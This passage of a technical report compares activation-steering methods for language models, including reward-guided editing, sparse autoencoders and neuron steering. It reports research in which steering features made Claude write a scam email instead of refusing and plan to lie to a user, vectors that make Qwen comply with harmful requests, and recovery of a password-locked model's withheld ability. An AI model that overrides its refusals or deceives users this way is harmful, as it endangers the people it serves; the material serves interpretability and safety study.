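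RE-Control changes the push at every token. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat text generation as a system to control. They let the unsteered model write answers and scored each finished answer with a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. They then trained a small network V, called a value function, to predict this final reward from the activation at any token in the answer. V's training target at each token is its own prediction at the next token, except at the last token, where the target is the actual reward.

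While the model runs, RE-Control starts with a push u of zero and repeats

u ← u + α∇V(a + u)

a set number of times before each new token. In this formula α is the step size, and the gradient passes only through V, which has two or three layers. Each push acts on the last layer's activation, the place where Subramani and colleagues' fixed vectors worked worst, but RE-Control can choose a new one for every token.

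Kong and colleagues compared RE-Control with a fixed push along the weights of a linear regression that predicts reward. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna-7B's answers to reference answers 57.6% of the time without steering, 64.3% with the fixed push and 75.6% with RE-Control. A more recent version, *Pref-CTRL* (2026), also trains V on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### Data and cost

| Method | Training data | What training produces |
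|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | One sentence | One vector for that sentence |
| BiPO | Questions with two opposite answers | One vector |
| RePS | 72 questions per concept, each with two answers | One vector, or a low-rank edit |
| LoReFT | Examples of a task, about 170,000 for commonsense reasoning | R, W and b |
| RE-Control | Prompts from a set of 161,000 samples, plus scored answers | A value function |

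Difference in means needs one forward pass per text, whereas output optimisation needs a forward and a backward pass for every example at every step, plus tuning of its settings. Wu and colleagues made 72 tuning runs for each combination of loss and operator on their smaller models, and 168 on their larger ones. For RE-Control, collecting the data is a large part of the work. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) reports 349,000 prompts in one of its training sets and lists storage and training time as drawbacks.

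Choosing the strength α takes further computation, because researchers usually generate hundreds of steered answers for each vector to find the best value. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train α together with v. This makes it hard to keep αv at a sensible size, because both factors change during training. They derive step sizes proportional to √n for α and 1/√n for v, where n is the number of values in the model's activations, so that the product of the two step sizes stays constant as models get wider. A developer then tunes the settings once per layer instead of once per concept.

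Another way to spread the computation across concepts is to train a hypernetwork, which produces a steering vector from a description of a concept. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains one by passing the gradient through the vector into the hypernetwork's weights. Training took 16,000 descriptions and a hypernetwork built from a copy of the model being steered, but it can then produce vectors for new concepts without further training.

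### A reachable push

All these methods assume that some change they can make to the model's activations will produce the desired output. Whether such a change exists depends on the layer, the kind of operator and the limit on its size. Subramani and colleagues' method, for example, failed at both ends of GPT-2. None of these methods assumes that the model itself ever uses the direction of that change to represent the concept.

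Suppose the two-dimensional example had a third number that is 0 on every text given to the model, but would strongly affect the later layers if it changed. Difference in means, PCA and a probe that starts from zero would give this number no weight. Output optimisation would give it weight, because the loss depends only on the effect on the output. The resulting vector would steer well but reveal nothing about how the model processes ordinary text.

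LoReFT's development involved the same shift. Its formula comes from an interpretability experiment that replaces part of one activation with the corresponding part of an activation from another input, to test whether that part carries a concept. The experiment takes the replacement values from a real text, whereas LoReFT learns them, so they need not be values that any text produces.

There is some evidence that the search finds similar vectors wherever it starts, at least when the target is a whole sentence. Subramani and colleagues started from eight random points for each of 64 sentences. For 63 of the sentences, all eight resulting vectors reproduced the sentence perfectly. In a plot of the vectors for 20 of the sentences, those for the same sentence clustered together.

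But the solution changes with the way the vector is applied. Bao and colleagues trained some vectors to act at every position and others to act on only a few tokens of the prompt. They found that the two kinds work through different mechanisms and have different optimal directions. If one concept in one model has several best directions, an optimised vector is better understood as the answer to a particular control problem than as the model's own direction for the concept. (Whether quite different vectors can have the same effect is a separate matter, which comes up later.)

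### Overfitting to the prompts

An optimiser may fit accidents of its training examples, especially when a vector has thousands of adjustable numbers and there are only 72 examples. The usual check is to test on new prompts. Wu and colleagues used ten unseen instructions per concept, five to choose the strength and five to measure the result. Their vectors still worked, so they weren't merely fitted to the training questions. Extra flexibility didn't reliably help, however. On the two largest models, LoReFT did much worse than a single vector, although more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

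Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) optimised steering vectors on a single example and reported that these could control safety-relevant behaviours. This suggests that small training sets don't always produce useless vectors. The choice of target probably matters, because Subramani and colleagues also used one example but rewarded one exact sentence.

New concepts are a harder test than new prompts, and only methods such as Sun and colleagues' network can be tested on them, since the others train on each concept separately. With a 2-billion-parameter model, their best network scored 0.74 out of 2 on concepts from its training set and 0.61 on new ones. With a 9-billion-parameter model, it scored 1.09 and 0.93. Plain prompting did slightly better on the new concepts, so they weren't harder in themselves. The network had therefore overfitted somewhat, but most of its ability carried over.

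### Overfitting to the score

Testing a vector on new prompts can't reveal a fault in the score itself. Bao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini both to write the training answers and to judge the steered ones. A vector that encoded some pattern typical of GPT-4o mini's answers along with the concept could score well on every new prompt.

A score can also leave out things that matter. Bao and colleagues' training data rewards mentioning a concept and contains nothing about arithmetic. These are their accuracy figures on a short test of arithmetic word problems, for vectors trained on likelihood:

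| Condition | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79% | 93% | 97% |
| Prompt asks for the concept | 61% | 89% | 93% |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 51% | 68% | 78% |
| Vector at every position | 11% | 9% | 7% |

Some of the accuracy loss comes from the task, because accuracy also falls when a prompt asks for an irrelevant concept. The vector causes the rest, and restricting it to four tokens avoids much of that loss.

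Optimised vectors don't always do this much harm. Cao and colleagues tested four BiPO vectors on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original 45.9%. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, because their vectors changed the assistant's personality instead of inserting an unrelated topic, and BiPO's loss penalises departures from the original model.

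The standard remedy is regularisation, a penalty or limit that discourages extreme solutions. Kong and colleagues' objective subtracts a penalty proportional to ‖u‖² from the expected reward. In practice, they get a similar effect by using small steps and few repetitions. They found that larger steps raised the reward at first and then lowered it. Other methods in Wehner and colleagues' survey penalise changes to the model's overall next-token probabilities, or favour operators with few non-zero entries. All of these limit how far the optimiser can exploit flaws in the score, but they don't correct those flaws.

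Kurzeja and colleagues used a version of BiPO to train steering vectors for Google's Gemini 1.5 models. The vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, by more than 10% and mostly preserved the models' other abilities. The researchers were still reluctant to draw firm conclusions because they doubted that TruthfulQA measures truthfulness.

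## How does unsupervised feature learning supply a direction, and what does it assume?

Input reading and output optimisation both start with a concept and look for an operator that fits it. Unsupervised feature learning finds directions first, and the concept matters only when somebody chooses one of them. It usually uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), although Wehner and colleagues also include a method that looks for pushes with large, predictable effects on later layers.

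### Superposition

A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions that are all perpendicular to one another. If each concept needed its own perpendicular direction, a layer whose activations contained 4,000 numbers could represent only 4,000 concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent many more than this by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) combines this hypothesis with the linear representation hypothesis to justify using SAEs, and calls each concept that has a direction a feature.

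Three features can share a plane if their directions are, for example, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is active, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring the negative values correctly leaves only feature 1. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each appears to have a strength of 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at the same time, which is what "sparse" means here.

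### The autoencoder

An SAE is a small second network that tries to recover these features from the activations alone. For each activation a, its encoder computes one value per feature:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·a + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is feature i's row in the encoder matrix and bᵢ is a learned offset. The list of values is the sparse code. It is much longer than the activation, but nearly all of its entries are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain:

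â = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is feature i's column in the decoder matrix and c is another learned offset. Templeton and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together to minimise

average of ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises using many features or large values, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making every fᵢ tiny and every column correspondingly long.

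The three features in the plane show why the loss needs both terms. A dictionary with the columns (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) could rebuild any activation in the plane exactly, so the reconstruction term alone doesn't favour the true directions. But rebuilding feature 2 with this dictionary takes two entries, 0.5 and 0.87, which add a penalty of 1.37λ, while a dictionary of the three true directions needs only one entry of 1, with a penalty of λ.

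The penalty also makes the values too small. If a single feature has strength s and a column of length 1, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = s − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage and believe it does significant harm. Later designs try to avoid it.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

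### Encoder rows and decoder columns

Each feature has two vectors with the same dimension as the activation. The encoder row eᵢ detects the feature, and the decoder column dᵢ is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. These two vectors can point in different directions.

Suppose two features have the columns d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A detector for feature 1 should not respond to feature 2. The row e₁ = (1, −0.75) satisfies this, since e₁·d₁ = 1 and e₁·d₂ = 0. The matching row for feature 2 is e₂ = (0, 1.25). Feature 1's row and column are 37 degrees apart because a good detector has to exclude the effect of whatever else varies. A probe's weights can differ from a difference in means for much the same reason.

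When both features are active, adding d₁ to the activation raises f₁ by 1 and leaves f₂ unchanged. Adding e₁ would raise f₁ by 1.56 but also lower f₂ by 0.94. This is why researchers steer with the decoder column. (A real dictionary has more features than dimensions, so its rows can't cancel all the interference exactly.)

### Two ways to steer with a feature

The simplest method is to add the column, a + αdᵢ, as with any other steering vector.

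The alternative is clamping, which sets the feature's value to a chosen number t. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the reconstruction â and the error a − â, replaced fᵢ with t, rebuilt the activation, and added the error back. Everything except feature i's own contribution cancels, which leaves

a* = a + (t − fᵢ)dᵢ

Clamping therefore also adds a multiple of the decoder column, but the amount depends on how active the feature already is. It adds tdᵢ if fᵢ is zero and nothing if fᵢ already equals t, so unlike CAA, it doesn't overshoot when the behaviour is already present. The formula also uses only one encoder row and one decoder column, so a developer who has chosen a feature doesn't have to run the rest of the autoencoder.

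Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use a variant that increases fᵢ by a set amount and passes on the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error. The model therefore loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and would lose it even if fᵢ were left unchanged.

### Feature steering in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues' experiments were the first to show feature steering in a large commercial model. Before steering with a feature, they worked out what it responded to. One was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. They concluded that it represented errors in code. They then clamped this and other features to multiples of the highest value that each had reached on the SAE's training data:

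| Feature | Clamped to | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | Described itself as the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3× | Produced an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5× | Gave the result that faulty code would have produced without the fault |
| Addition | 5× | Gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Scam emails | 10× | Wrote a scam email instead of refusing |
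| Secrecy | 5× | Planned to lie to the user |
| AI assistant | −2× | Described itself as a person |

The researchers interpreted each feature from texts where it was active, then correctly predicted what would happen when they forced it on in other texts. This is good evidence that these directions affect the model's behaviour as their descriptions suggest. It is weaker evidence about the average feature, because the researchers picked the examples and didn't set out to measure how well features steer in general.

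They usually had to clamp features well outside their natural range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, whereas clamping changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model wrote nonsense. Using large multiples also assumes that a direction keeps its meaning as the strength grows, which may not hold. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and a pair of vectors that each steer towards one task but towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, and SAE features may well be more consistent, but the result shows that a direction doesn't have to stand for one concept.

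### Choosing a feature by its inputs

To steer with a dictionary, researchers first have to find the right feature in it. They usually collect the texts on which each feature has its highest values and describe what those texts have in common, and they now mostly use language models to write the descriptions. They can also start from the concept by running a few prompts about it and listing the active features. With a labelled dataset, they can pick the feature that best separates positive from negative examples.

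Searching a collection for texts that activate a direction can only find texts already in the collection. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) instead trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction. The model succeeded for 89% of the SAE features it had not seen in training. Anyone can check whether a text activates the direction by running it through the original model.

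A larger dictionary can make it harder to choose a feature, because one feature can split into several. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour gave suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks. Features with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so a short list of the highest-scoring features can leave out useful parts of a split concept.

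### Choosing a feature by its effect

The inputs that activate a feature may say little about what it does. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and looked for the features that made "sad" a likelier continuation than "happy". They scored each one by its attribution,

fᵢ × (g·dᵢ)

where g is the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to the activation. It is the same kind of gradient that output optimisation uses to train a vector. The two highest-scoring features represented a desire to be alone and sadness. Ranking by average value, and leaving out features that respond to the start of the text, kept the desire to be alone at the top. But the next two places went to features for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone".

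Arad and colleagues turned this difference into two scores. They first multiply a feature's decoder column by the model's final matrix, after normalisation, and list the 20 tokens with the highest logits. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. To get the output score, they steer strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculate

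P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where p and r are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token from the list, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it.

They scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored highly on both.

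One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to continue "She saw" with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

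Without feature selection, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number at random didn't help. This test is somewhat circular, since the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

Arad and colleagues also used a more independent test from AxBench, a steering benchmark on which a language model rates the answers. They report that selection improved SAE steering two- to threefold, but that figure compares their scores with an earlier team's. In their own runs with the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (about 86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 21%). Selection also removes concepts whose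 features score badly, so part of the gain comes from attempting fewer concepts. The output score helps predict which features will steer, but it can't supply a better feature for a concept whose feature scores badly.

The score may also miss useful features. It relies on a list of tokens that a feature would promote if it acted on the output directly, which suits a concrete word like "hair" better than an abstract concept like secrecy. In Gemma, features from the middle layers had low scores of both kinds, yet Templeton and colleagues took all their features from the middle of Claude. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, and this steered better than the output score on all three models tested.

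### Where supervision returns

Learning a dictionary requires no labels, but steering with it requires information about the concept. Labelled texts and descriptions of the texts that activate a feature provide the kind of information input reading uses, and tests of a feature's effect provide the kind output optimisation uses. Arad and colleagues' output score requires no data about a particular concept, but someone still has to recognise that, for example, a list of words for hair matches the concept they want.

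Unsupervised feature learning needs much less supervision than the other families, because the supervision only has to pick out a feature that has already been learned. The largest Claude dictionary has 33,554,432 features, which is 2²⁵, so 25 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one. An input-reading method has to estimate thousands of numbers from its examples. This difference may explain a result that Templeton and colleagues found in a few case studies. They took the few examples that had helped them find a feature and subtracted the average negative activation from the average positive one. In most cases, the resulting vector failed to steer the model as intended, even where the feature succeeded. They don't claim that this would hold with larger datasets.

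The disadvantage is that the examples can only select a direction and can't improve it. If no column matches the concept, adding more examples won't create one.

### What reconstruction can miss

The approach therefore assumes that the wanted behaviour corresponds to a direction, or a small set of them, that recurs in the SAE's training text but is active only some of the time. It also assumes that rebuilding activations from a sparse code finds directions that the model itself uses.

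The loss doesn't involve the later layers, so it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the learned features. In the earlier example with two clouds of activations, the two numbers had variances of 4 and 0.25 within each class. Ignoring the variation in the first number would add 4 to the average reconstruction error, while ignoring it in the second would add just 0.25, even if the later layers responded only to the second. Representing that example's third number, which is zero on all ordinary text, wouldn't reduce an SAE's loss. Like input reading, feature learning finds only what ordinary text produces. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is only a proxy for finding interpretable features, and that they have no ground truth to check it against.

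The dictionary may also lack the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They found that a dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept that appeared at least about once every N tokens in the training text, where N is the number of features that aren't dead. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion such features.

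Wehner and colleagues give honesty as an example of a concept that an engineer might want and fail to find. Templeton and colleagues did find a feature for openness and honesty in Claude. When asked to forget a word, the model normally claimed to have done so, but it answered accurately when they clamped this feature. However, they found the feature by searching an already trained dictionary, and had no way to request it in advance.

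When a dictionary has no feature for a concept, a combination of other features may still represent it. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A developer could steer with a sum of such features, but would first have to find the right combination and weights, which is much of the work the dictionary was meant to save.

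### Steering with neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that this second network is often unnecessary. A neuron, which is one unit in a feed-forward block, computes a single value from the residual stream and adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by that value, to the stream. Its input weights therefore act like an encoder row and its output vector like a decoder column, but both come from the model's own training.

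Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition could explain this, because a network with more concepts than neurons would have to share neurons between concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the SAE features they checked had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, and that randomly chosen neurons were harder to interpret than randomly chosen features.

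In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers have misread the evidence and that much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that grow by association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak responses one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

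Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, conclude that a neuron can look polysemantic from its inputs while having a consistent effect. Arad and colleagues found the same gap between the inputs and effects of SAE features. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

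Neurons are also fairly sparse. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron values in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. The study still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token when allowed the same rise in loss. The share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be harder to explain in full, though steering requires only a few suitable neurons.

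*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on steering. Shone and Dunlap choose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then steer with their output vectors. These vectors steered about as well as trained methods, without requiring a trained dictionary. A neuron's output vector is also more likely than an SAE column to be a direction the model uses, because the model adds it to the residual stream whenever the neuron is active.

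The wanted concept must still be available among the neurons. Developers can train a larger SAE to look for rarer concepts, but they can't add neurons to a finished model. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so one neuron may be too small a unit for some purposes. Someone still has to choose the neurons, using the same two kinds of evidence as for SAE features. The distinctive step in this way of finding a direction is choosing from a set of directions that existed before anyone specified the concept. The SAE's training objective can't be what defines the approach, since using neurons works without any reconstruction loss.

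## Do real methods fit into one family each?

Most of the best-known steering methods fit into one of the three families, but several others don't. Analysing four of these exceptions shows that the families differ in two separate ways: where the information about the concept comes from, and what the search for a direction measures.

### Large effects without labels

Mack and Turner wanted to find behaviours that nobody had thought to test a model for, such as a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Their first method, unsupervised steering vectors, adds a push at an early layer and looks for the one that most changes the activations at a later layer. Write Δ(θ) for the average change at the later layer when θ is added at the early one. In its simplest form, the method finds

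v = the vector of length 1 that maximises ‖Δ(Rv)‖

where R is a fixed size for the push. It then searches for further vectors at right angles to those it has already found. The reasoning is that the effect of a random push mostly fades over the following layers, so a push with a lasting effect probably lies along a direction that matters to the later computation.

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Deep causal transcoding*, also require the effect to be predictable. They approximate it with a small network:

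Δ(Rθ) ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ (exp(vᵢ·θ) − 1) uᵢ

Each vᵢ is a direction at the early layer and can serve as a steering vector. The matching uᵢ is the direction of the change vᵢ causes at the later layer, and αᵢ sets the size of that change. Fitting this network amounts to making the products uᵢ·Δ(Rvᵢ) large, with a penalty for pairs that resemble one another. A product is largest when uᵢ points along Δ(Rvᵢ), and it then equals ‖Δ(Rvᵢ)‖, the quantity that the earlier method maximised.

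Wehner and colleagues classify deep causal transcoding, like SAEs, as unsupervised feature learning. Both methods do learn many directions without concept labels and leave the choice among them until later. In one experiment, Mack and Turner learned 512 vectors for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat from at most 16 harmful requests. They then ranked the vectors by how much each one raised the logit of "Sure" relative to "Sorry" on 32 harmful requests, which included the training ones, and tested the top vector on 100 separate requests. Training only on harmful requests already biases the search towards refusal, so the method did use some information about the concept. Mack and Turner also found evidence of more than 200 linearly independent vectors that made this model comply.

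But the objective is much closer to output optimisation. Suppose that in the earlier two-dimensional example the later layers respond only to the second number. Maximising ‖Δ(Rv)‖ then gives (0, 1) or (0, −1), which lie on the same line that output optimisation finds, and it needs no positive or negative examples. The method would also find that example's third number, which an SAE would miss because it never varies in ordinary text. Mack and Turner cite this limitation as a reason for wanting an alternative to SAEs. In a model trained to withhold its mathematical ability unless it received a password, their best vector raised accuracy on a maths benchmark from 3% to 23%.

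### One vector that detects and steers

Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AxBench*, uses a single vector w of length 1 both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. The detection score for token i is

fᵢ = max(0, w·aᵢ)

During training, the method takes the average m of the k highest scores in a text and adds mw to the activation at every token. If k is 2 and the scores are 3, 1 and 0.5, it adds 2w everywhere. The loss is

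−Σₜ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, with mw added) + λ × (sum of the scores outside the top k)

where y is an answer that contains the concept. The likelihood term is the usual one in output optimisation. The penalty, which would be 0.5λ in this example, discourages w from responding to many tokens at once, much as an SAE's penalty discourages it from using many features.

The loss has no term for probing accuracy, although Wehner and colleagues describe it as a joint objective for probing accuracy and steering. The vector w learns indirectly to detect the concept, because the size of the push depends on w's own scores, and a w that responds to nothing in the text can't change the output. This was enough for ReFT-r1 to detect concepts about as well as a probe does. After training, the highest scores also help set the size of the push, as Sun and colleagues explain.

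Wehner and colleagues classify ReFT-r1 as output optimisation, which its likelihood term justifies. But later in the same survey, they cite it as a promising example of combining identification methods.

### A vector built to activate a feature

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its decoder column made the model write the digits of years. Their method, SAE-targeted steering, keeps the dictionary of features but builds a new vector for the effect they want:

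1. Steer the model at layer 12 with some vector x and let it write many short texts.
2. Run those texts back through the model as far as layer 12 and record the average value of each of the SAE's 16,384 features. Subtract the averages for texts written without steering. The result, y, is the effect of x.
3. Do this for 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE, and fit a linear prediction ŷ = xM + b.
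4. To target feature j, use the vector

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

Here Mⱼ is column j of M, the direction in which the predicted value of feature j rises fastest. The offset b is the prediction when x is zero, so it roughly captures the changes that steering causes regardless of which vector is used. Subtracting the second term moves s away from those side effects.

Chalnev and colleagues tested the method on nine targets, including anger, weddings and London. GPT-4o mini rated how well each text met the target and how coherent it was, and the score was the product of the two ratings. At the best strength for each method, the average score was 0.36 for targeted vectors, 0.22 for difference in means and 0.13 for the decoder column of the relevant feature. For London the scores were 0.54, 0.05 and 0.01. Difference in means did slightly better than targeted vectors on Christianity and about equally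 well on conspiracies.

This method uses all three families. The targets come from a dictionary learned without labels. The matrix M comes from observing how steering changes the model's output, although no gradient passes through the model. The researchers measure that output by feeding it back into the model and reading the activations.

### Imitating a prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treat prompting as a form of activation steering. They ask a model a question with an added instruction, such as to be sycophantic, and save its answer. They then run the same answer through the model without the instruction. Subtracting the activations without the instruction from those with it shows how the instruction changed them at each token.

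Averaging these differences would give a difference in means. But the average hides a lot, because the instruction changes some activations strongly and barely touches others. In the sycophancy examples, the largest changes tended to come at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could have turned either way. A fixed push αv can't reproduce this pattern at the layer where it acts. Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) therefore uses

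a + αλ(a)z

λ(a) = max(0, w·a + b)

where z is the direction of the push and λ(a) sets its size at each token. Unlike ReFT-r1, PSR can read along one direction, w, and push along another.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained PSR in two ways. One minimises the squared distance between the steered activations and those that the prompt produces, at the steered layer and every later layer. The other maximises the likelihood of the prompted answer. They trained fixed vectors in the same two ways for comparison. These are the scores out of 100 for how strongly the answers showed a trait, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with the strength set so that coherence was 80 out of 100:

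| Method, steering one layer | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Fixed vector, trained on likelihood | 72.5 | 88.4 | 69.5 |
| Fixed vector, trained to match activations | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| PSR, trained on likelihood | 89.6 | 96.8 | 83.3 |
| PSR, trained to match activations | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

Varying the strength by token helped in all three models. Training a fixed vector helped a great deal in the two Llama models but not in Qwen, where difference in means did better than both trained vectors.

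Matching activations was at least as good as likelihood here, but likelihood did better on instructions about the format of an answer. With PSR at one layer, Gemma 2 9B followed 66% of these instructions after training on likelihood and 48% after training to match activations. For several kinds of instruction, the matching loss barely improved during training. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a push along a single direction can't reproduce what those prompts do inside the model. Likelihood training can use any push that leads to the right answer, whether or not it reproduces those effects. So the objective can change the result considerably even with the same training data and form of intervention.

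A push can also be wrong at the layer where it is added and still have roughly the right effect in later layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering a single layer towards sycophancy moved that layer's activations further from the prompted ones, but moved the activations in later layers closer to them.

PSR is hard to place in one family. Like input reading, it starts from contrasting prompts, and its matching objective compares activations. But that objective also covers the later layers, and PSR's other objective is ordinary output optimisation. For the trait experiments, a judge model also scored the answers, and the researchers discarded those that were incoherent or didn't show the trait.

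### Two choices

Each of these methods combines two choices. The first is the source of information about the concept, which can be labelled texts, scores for text the model writes, or nothing until the directions have been found. The second is whether the objective measures only activations at the chosen layer or also how steering affects later computation. *STR* (2026), which fits steering vectors inside a trained replacement for part of a model, makes this second distinction between methods that use statistics of activations and methods that optimise through later computation.

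The survey's first two families differ mainly in their objectives. BiPO trains on pairs of answers that someone has already written and labelled, and CAA could use the same pairs. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues fitted difference in means, a probe and ReFT-r1 on the same 144 labelled examples per concept. Unsupervised feature learning differs from both families in its source of information, because it learns from unlabelled data.

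Methods exist for the other combinations, as we would expect if the two choices are independent. *LinEAS* (2025) takes two sets of prompts and trains changes at several layers together, so that the activations from one set are distributed like those from the other. It uses no output scores, but its objective accounts for how a change at one layer affects later layers. Wehner and colleagues describe methods that sort questions by whether the model answers them correctly and then compare the activations. These are input-reading methods whose labels come from scoring outputs. Kong and colleagues' RE-Control has a similar combination, because it learns to predict a reward from an activation but never measures the effect of a push during training.

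The following grid is this report's own analysis and doesn't appear in the survey:

| Source of information | Objective measures activations at the chosen layer | Objective measures effects further on |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts | CAA, probes, MiMiC | BiPO, RePS, LoReFT, ReFT-r1, PSR, LinEAS |
| Scores for the model's own output | Comparing questions answered correctly and incorrectly, RE-Control | Cai and colleagues' method |
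| None until someone chooses a direction | SAEs, clustering | Unsupervised steering vectors, deep causal transcoding, SAE-targeted steering |

Every cell in the table has at least one method, though the middle row has few. Cai and colleagues' method samples outputs and adjusts the vector to make the best-scoring output more likely. "Clustering" refers to a method that sorts activations into two groups without labels and subtracts one group's average from the other's. Wehner and colleagues classify it as input reading, even though it uses the same source of information as an SAE.

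The grid doesn't put every method in exactly one cell either. ReFT-r1's penalty applies to activations at the chosen layer, and PSR also uses a judge's scores of the model's own output. SAE-targeted steering could belong in the middle row if the chosen feature's value counts as a score for the text.

### What the survey claims

None of this contradicts Wehner and colleagues, who call the families "broad categories" and their eight examples prototypical, and who encourage researchers to combine approaches. For example, they suggest taking a vector from input reading and training it further on outputs, or using an SAE to remove unrelated features from it. Their classification is useful even though a method can belong to more than one family, because it usually gives a fair idea of what data a method needs and how its developer will look for a direction.

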